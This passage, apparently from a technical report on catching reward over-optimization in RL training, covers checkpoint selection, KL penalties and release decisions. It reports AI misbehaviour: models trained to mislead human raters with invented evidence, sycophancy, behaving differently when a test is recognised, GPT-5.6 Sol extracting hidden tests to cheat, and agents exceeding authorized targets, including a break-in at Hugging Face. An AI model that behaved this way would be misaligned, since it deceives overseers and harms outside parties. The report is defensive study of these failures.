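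Roelofs and colleagues examined many of these competitions in 2019 and, according to Schneider and colleagues' summary, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel during a competition, though with considerable variance. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviews six contests in predicting future values and finds no substantial overfitting, even though contestants repeatedly used the same validation data to choose features and hyperparameters. One explanation it offers is that the public leaderboard acted as a second check, because contestants who had overfitted to their own validation data would see their public score drop.

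One exception was a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, which attracted close to 2,000 participants. The team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score, which produced a sharp peak on the public data that did not appear on the private data.

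The Kaggle results are reassuring about ordinary test-set reuse, but they apply only partly to RL. The public and private leaderboards use the same metric, so comparing them can reveal overfitting to particular examples but not a flaw in the metric.

RL teams also often select on less data, especially when specialists have to grade the answers. With a few hundred prompts, chance can easily determine which of two good checkpoints scores higher. A team that automates its search can make hundreds of comparisons in a week, which is closer to the Higgs team's method than to occasional manual submissions.

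Neighbouring checkpoints from the same RL run give similar answers, so they have fewer independent chances to score well by luck than the same number of unrelated policies. Choosing among forty checkpoints from one run may produce no more selection bias than choosing among ten unrelated policies. A team can estimate this bias for its own runs by picking the checkpoint that scores best on half of its prompts, measuring how far that checkpoint's score drops on the other half, and repeating this with many random splits.

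### Choosing a KL penalty

A team that chooses the strength of the KL penalty by proxy reward can easily get it wrong. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point and earn more proxy reward, so this method tends to favour no penalty.

Selecting by the reference metric gives a less obvious answer. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping and didn't change the gold score at a given distance. The table below applies this to the earlier worked example, in which the gold score peaks at a distance of 10.3. The runs' final distances are invented.

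| Penalty | Distance at the end of the run | Gold score at the end | Best gold score during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.01 | 3.09 |
| Moderate | 12 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| Strong | 5 | 2.59 | 2.59 |

A team that always keeps the final checkpoint will think the moderate penalty is vital, but if it picked the best checkpoint from each run, it would find that the moderate penalty makes no difference and the strong one does harm. If Gao and colleagues' finding holds, a team that selects checkpoints this way could skip the search over penalties and train once without one, saving checkpoints often and choosing among them with the reference metric.

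The moderate penalty is still useful to a team that can't evaluate often, because its run ends close to the peak and the final checkpoint is almost as good as the best one. Without a penalty, the policy reaches its peak and then gets worse as training continues.

Dropping the penalty because of this result alone would be risky. The result may depend on the hyperparameters, and Gao and colleagues tested it with only one policy size and one reward model size, both 1.2 billion parameters. Their RL algorithm, PPO, also discourages large moves away from the most recent version of the policy. This slows the growth of KL divergence and seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, though the researchers couldn't explain why. A team using a different algorithm may not get this protection.

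*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports a better result for the penalty. For policies trained against a cautious combination of several reward models' scores, adding a small KL penalty prevented over-optimization without reducing performance. The two findings may be compatible, since a penalty that works like early stopping would also prevent a late decline. But the second study suggests that how well a penalty works depends on the reward used with it, so a team that changes its reward model should retune the penalty.

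Such a search adds candidates quickly. Five penalty strengths with twenty checkpoints each make 100 candidates, and the best score could then be overstated by as much as 5.5 points. The team also needs more than one run per strength if it wants to learn which penalty is best. A single run of each will show which of its trained policies is best, but a different random seed might reverse the order of the penalties.

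### Setting a limit for each reward

A reward often combines several scores, such as helpfulness and safety, and each may stop being a good guide to the true objective at a different point. Stopping the run early is then too late for some scores and too soon for others. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues instead used measurements of the true objective to set a separate limit for each score (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, 2024).

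They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One part of the reward was METEOR, an automatic score for how closely the wording matches what the person in the original conversation said. The other part measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The true objective was an average of other automatic measures of vocabulary, quality and diversity.

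To find the limits, the researchers first trained policies on one component at a time, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they called the component's value at the peak its proxy point. But the two components are correlated, so raising one also changes the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both components. Its highest point was at a different pair of values from the two proxy points, and using that pair as the limits gave better results.

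Their most successful method then solves the problem

maximize −KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every component i,

where vᵢ is the policy's average score on component i and θᵢ is the limit for that component. In words, the policy should reach every limit while moving as little as possible from its starting point.

The method does this by adjusting the weight of each component during training. If the limit for intent is 0.48 and the policy scores 0.45, the weight on intent goes up. If the policy scores 0.50, the weight goes down and can become negative, so that training pushes the score back towards 0.48. The team needs to know the limits but doesn't have to choose fixed weights.

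The researchers tuned this method and ordinary PPO with ten preliminary runs each, then trained each one five times. This method scored higher on the evaluation measure and remained more stable when they trained for three times as long. A similar method that let the policy exceed the limits did slightly worse by the end of training. Another method, which maximized the original reward while keeping each component below its limit, also did worse, and the researchers attributed this to unstable training.

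The limits had to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered them by 10%, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. Raising them by 10% also worsened the results, because the policy optimized both components past the point where they were useful. A limit chosen from a few noisy evaluations could easily be off by this much.

Finding the limits took several complete runs, so the researchers also tried searching for them during a single run. The program trains the policy to meet one pair of limits, measures the evaluation score, and uses that score to choose the next pair. This took much less total computation and performed well, although some searches ended at a pair that was better than nearby pairs but not the best overall. The researchers caution that the range of achievable limits was small, so the search may have started close to a good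 answer.

The experiment covers one task, one small model and two reward components. It used the same average of automatic measures to set the limits and to evaluate the results, so it's unclear whether people would have preferred the resulting conversations. The method still needs measurements of the true objective, but only to choose a few numbers, not to reward every response.

### Releasing a sycophantic GPT-4o

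Choosing a policy to release is the last selection a developer makes. OpenAI chose badly in April 2025 when it released the flattering GPT-4o update described earlier, which went through a selection process much like the one above. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. It initially thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A team that selects each change separately does not measure the policy it will release until the end, so it has to treat the combined model as a new candidate.

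That model then went through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Only the experts had doubts, mostly about tone and style. Despite these subjective doubts, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on the ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then looks like an improvement in the trial. The experts' doubts were independent of the reward, so they deserved more weight than the number of experts suggested.

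OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

Before this, OpenAI had mostly used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception to track progress, and the tests couldn't block a release by themselves. OpenAI has since committed to treating such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is an imperfect measurement or an expert's judgement. It also decided to add tests for sycophancy.

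This turns the experts' opinion into a minimum standard that user approval can't outweigh. It will also block some good updates, since experts can dislike a harmless change in style. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it's hard to estimate how many good updates it would block.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite choice and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October, as one that could carry out complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in comments that several news outlets reported.

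Jain said that the model had improved in some respects, including "model laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). But it didn't reliably stay within its tasks and permissions, and didn't always tell users clearly what it had done. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model.

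This is how a minimum score should work. A model that gives up less often will complete more tasks, so an average over all tasks could well have favoured Astra. Persistence may have contributed to the problem, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to exceed its permissions, although the reports don't establish this. The tests that stopped the release also measured the relevant behaviour directly, whereas in the GPT-4o case OpenAI had to rely on a few testers' impressions.

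Press coverage of the decision includes no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how far Astra fell short or whether OpenAI set its standard before seeing the results. They also can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept to that standard if Astra had missed it by less.

OpenAI plans to keep Astra's underlying model and train it further with RL, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If OpenAI trains several successors and releases the first to pass the internal tests that Astra failed, it will have used those tests for selection. A pass would then be weaker evidence than Astra's failure was, and OpenAI would need new tests of the same behaviour to find out whether the problem was gone.

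## Where monitoring misses the divergence

Nearly all of these methods assume that the reference metric falls when the true objective does, and early enough for the team to act. This assumption can fail even when the team measures often and follows its alarm rule. For example, human raters may make the same mistakes as the reward model, or the policy may behave better in tests than in use.

### Raters who share the reward model's mistakes

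A reward model that learns from people's choices also learns their mistakes, so training on it can produce outputs that both the model and the people rate too highly. Gao and colleagues left this out of their experiments but note that labelers sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

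Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the problem with human raters. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to decide which was right. Raters of programs had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers compared these verdicts with more reliable ones. For each question, they used the judgments of three to five people who had no time limit, and for each program, the results of an average of 34 tests.

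| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

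Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. A team using these raters' approval as its reference metric would have seen it rise along with the proxy and missed the divergence. In the second experiment, the raters ended up wrong more often than chance.

The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. In a pilot study, raters had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers designed the programming reward to imitate this. The programming result therefore depends partly on this deliberate match between the reward and the raters' testing, but both question-answering rewards came from ordinary human judgments.

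The raters were unreliable even before training, and people with more time would probably do better. But a team that checked its programming raters only at the start would have recorded an error rate of 31%, which was badly out of date by the end. The team would need to repeat the check on the current policy's outputs.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and raters accept 90% of those. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 41% to 65%, approval rises from 65.5% to 77.5%, although the policy is no better. The team can correct for this by having raters judge some answers whose correctness it already knows. If a is the approval rate, t the share of correct answers that raters accept and f the share of wrong answers they accept, then

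share correct = (a − f) / (t − f).

This gives (0.775 − 0.65)/(0.90 − 0.65), or 50%, with the new value of f, and about 74% with the old one. The correction assumes that raters make mistakes as often on the questions with known answers as on the rest, which may not be true if nobody knows the answers to the hardest questions.

Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them. Detectors may not help much either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on the misleading outputs from ordinary training.

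### Sudden changes

Even an accurate reference metric gives little warning if the policy changes abruptly. Pan and colleagues found phase transitions for four of their nine proxies, three in traffic and one in the pandemic simulator. At some policy size, the proxy reward rose sharply while the true reward dropped just as abruptly. A team that had measured the true reward of every smaller policy could have fit a smooth trend to the results and still predicted the next size badly.

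It's less clear that the same thing happens between checkpoints of a single run, because the four transitions come from comparing separately trained policies of different sizes. The researchers varied the length of training only in the Atari game, which didn't produce any of the four transitions. Their results are a good reason not to rely on a small pilot policy when training a larger one, but they don't show how quickly a single policy can change during training.

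Frequent checkpoints limit how long a sudden change during a run can go unnoticed. With an evaluation every 50 steps, the policy would train for at most 50 steps after the change before the next evaluation. That one evaluation would be enough to detect a large drop, since with 500 fresh prompts per checkpoint, a fall from 60% to 40% is more than six standard errors. But no schedule would give advance warning if the earlier scores showed nothing unusual.

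Because the proxy also jumped at these transitions, a team can run an extra evaluation whenever the proxy reward rises unusually fast. A fast rise alone isn't a reason to stop the run, because it may be a real improvement.

A flat proxy curve can be misleading too. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy adjust its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulator, more testing for infections gave the policy better information, but the proxy again stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. A team that gives its policy a new tool or better data should therefore measure the reference metric again, even if the proxy hasn't changed.

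Good average results can also hide a bad run. In a version of the Atari game that rewarded survival and discouraged shooting, policies with more parameters generally earned more true reward. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, so they earned a high proxy reward without flying. The team therefore has to evaluate the particular policy it plans to use.

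Language models may become harder to predict as they become more capable. Gao and colleagues say their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They think it is plausible that more capable systems will do so, and that this could cause phase changes that break their smooth scaling laws.

### Harms too rare to appear in a sample

A policy might do something dangerous in only one of every 1,000 outputs. If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance that n outputs contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 500, this is about 61%, so an evaluation of 500 outputs will miss the dangerous behavior more often than not.

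The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 500 outputs without a failure, the team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

| True failure rate | Chance that 500 outputs contain no failures | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
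|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | About 30,000 |

Detecting a change in the failure rate takes even more data. The sample-size formula used earlier for alarms gives about 23,500 outputs per checkpoint to detect a rise from one to two failures per 1,000. Yet for a service that gives a million answers a day, that rise means 1,000 more failures daily.

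Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint helps detect a fall in the average but makes rare harms easier to miss. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always triggers a failure. A fixed set of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the failure won't appear at any of the twenty checkpoints. With 500 new prompts at each checkpoint, the chance of missing the failure every time is less than one in 20,000. A team can keep a fixed set for comparing averages and add a smaller, changing set to look for rare problems.

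Choosing prompts where failures are likely helps more than adding random ones. Suppose 2% of prompts ask about combining medicines, and the policy gives dangerous advice on 5% of those, for an overall rate of one in 1,000. Testing 59 prompts about combining medicines gives a 95% chance of finding the problem, while random sampling needs about 3,000 prompts for the same chance. But the team has to suspect the right topic, and it can't convert the 5% rate into a rate in ordinary use without knowing how common the topic is.

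A classifier that takes little compute can also screen many outputs and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are failures, and the classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the healthy outputs, or about 10,000. Reviewers would then read about 11 outputs for each failure they found, instead of 1,000. Any failure the classifier can't detect will still get through.

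OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) illustrates how rare such behaviour can be. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how the developers will grade, reward or oversee a model when this isn't part of the scenario. After manual review, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Metagaming doesn't cause harm by itself, and it was much more common in tests.

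### Policies that recognize a test

A policy with evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell a test from ordinary use, may behave well in the test and differently elsewhere. This awareness may grow during training and make the reference metric look steadily better.

OpenAI found such growth in an experimental training run from the development of its o3 model. It had first described the run in September 2025 with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The run used RL to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. On tests of whether the model would deceive or disobey people, which OpenAI hadn't trained it on, the share of samples in which it wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of engineering skill, the share stayed at zero, although broader reasoning about grading increased there too.

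If a policy behaves better when it recognizes a test, its misbehaviour in use can rise while the reference metric barely changes. In an invented example, a policy misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but only 2% of the cases it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 2% of the tests, the measured rate is 9.8%. Suppose its misbehaviour in ordinary cases then rises by a fifth, to 12%, while the rate in recognized tests is still 2%. If it now recognizes 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate is 9.9%.

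The o3 run didn't follow this pattern exactly. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had already submitted in private, and it could falsify the copy. The model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. A policy that recognizes a test can also misjudge what earns a good grade, so awareness may worsen its score.

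Later models show no steady trend in how often they write about being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about grading in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. According to the news outlet Forkast, Apollo found awareness of an alignment test in 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. The drop may mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognized fewer tests, or that it recognized them without writing that it had.

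Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found evidence that the second explanation is possible. They used a probe on the internal activity of six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, to separate ordinary user prompts from a set of test prompts. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. But when the models answered the test prompts, a language-model judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the responses. The probe's score also barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and for most models a random direction did about as well.

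Benchmark questions differ in style from what real users write, so the probe doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested. But when the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the evaluation side, some models mentioned tests more often, so the probe had picked up something related to awareness. In practice, written reasoning can't show that a model is unaware of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* makes the same point about monitoring outputs, which would systematically miss models that act on awareness without expressing it.

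It is still unclear how much evaluation awareness changes models' behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another, by Knecht and colleagues, in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on open models' answers. Apollo also found that GPT-5 samples that mentioned a test contained fewer covert actions overall, but differences between test environments explained this.

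A flat score is hard to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates (2026)* compares an early and a late checkpoint from the o3 run. Metagaming was higher in the late checkpoint, while the measured signs of reward-seeking were roughly flat. The paper's preferred explanation is that reward-seeking had grown and metagaming had corrupted the measurement. This is plausible, but the result would look much the same if reward-seeking hadn't changed.

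A fall in measured misbehavior can be just as ambiguous. In an OpenAI test that pressed the model to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples between the end of the capability run and the released version of o3. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down.

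The most direct remedy is to make the evaluation as similar to real use as possible, for example by taking prompts from real conversations and including the tools and files a user would have. A team can also compare two versions of a task that differ only in whether they contain a clue that the task is a test. If the policy behaves better when the clue is present, the ordinary test score is probably too optimistic. If there is no difference, the team has learned only that this clue had no detectable effect, because the policy may have recognized both versions as tests.

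Recording at every checkpoint how often the policy mentions tests takes little effort and gives some warning. The team shouldn't penalize these mentions in training, for the same reason it shouldn't train against other detectors.

### Cheating on the reference metric

A policy can also game the reference metric directly, even if training never rewards it for that metric. During the o3 run, OpenAI saw the model search its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there. A habit like that can carry over from the tests that supply the reward to held-out tests.

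METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

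| How METR treated detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. To see why it matters how cheating is counted, suppose a policy attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 60%, but leaves only five tasks. When METR excluded cheating attempts, it similarly had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

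Counting cheating as failure is usually the best choice for monitoring a training run, because a program that passes by copying the answer is useless to anyone who needs working software. This may understate what the policy can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. That matters more for METR's purpose of measuring how capable the model was than for detecting over-optimization.

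The choice applies only to cheating that somebody detects. Suppose cheating rises from 10% to 30% of attempts during training, every cheating attempt passes the tests, and reviewers catch half of them. Undetected cheating then adds 5 points to the reference metric at first and 15 points later, so the metric can rise by 10 points without any improvement in honest work.

Keeping the tests and answers on a separate system that the policy can't access removes the easiest ways to cheat. Reviewers should still read the full record of successful attempts, especially on tasks the policy had always failed before. The team should also report the number of detected cheating attempts separately from the success rate. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so these need to stay the same across checkpoints.

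A drop in detected misbehavior isn't necessarily a good sign. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, METR might become more concerned, because the models may have learned to evade detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

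### Damage before the next evaluation

Checkpoint evaluations measure a policy after it has acted. This delay mostly wastes computing time if the policy only writes answers for a grader, but a policy that can send messages, change files or use the internet may do harm before anyone sees a score. If a team evaluates every six hours and scoring takes two, a policy that starts deleting files just after one evaluation can continue for almost eight hours before a bad result arrives.

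Training also produces many more actions than evaluation does. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy wrote about a million answers in training, while the panel graded only about 5,700. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would appear about ten times in training but would have only a 6% chance of appearing at all in the evaluations. Those runs produced only text, but an agent with access to real systems would have taken such an action about ten times before the evaluations were likely to catch it once.

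In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows that evaluating a capable agent can be dangerous, and more frequent evaluations of the same kind would have given the agents more opportunities to cause harm. The agents weren't in training, so this isn't an example of RL causing damage partway through a run.

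A team therefore needs controls that work before or during an action. It can keep training and evaluation away from real systems, require approval for irreversible actions, and stop a run automatically when an agent tries to reach something outside its task. Because isolation can fail, a separate system that the agents can't alter should monitor for unexpected connections. These controls also need their own tests, because a reference score for finished work won't show whether they are effective.

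After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. In this test, run without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so 0% of the time. The upper limit on Astra's true rate depends on the number of attempts, and even 300 attempts without a violation would leave it at about 1%.

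Tests based on past incidents may also lead developers to favour models that misbehave only where nobody is watching, as OpenAI described in its work on metagaming. This can happen if developers turn each failure they catch into a test and then improve the model's score on it. Repeated use can make such a test less informative, just as it does with a selection set. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Developers can learn more by also writing new tests after training, with different tasks and different ways to exceed the model's permissions.
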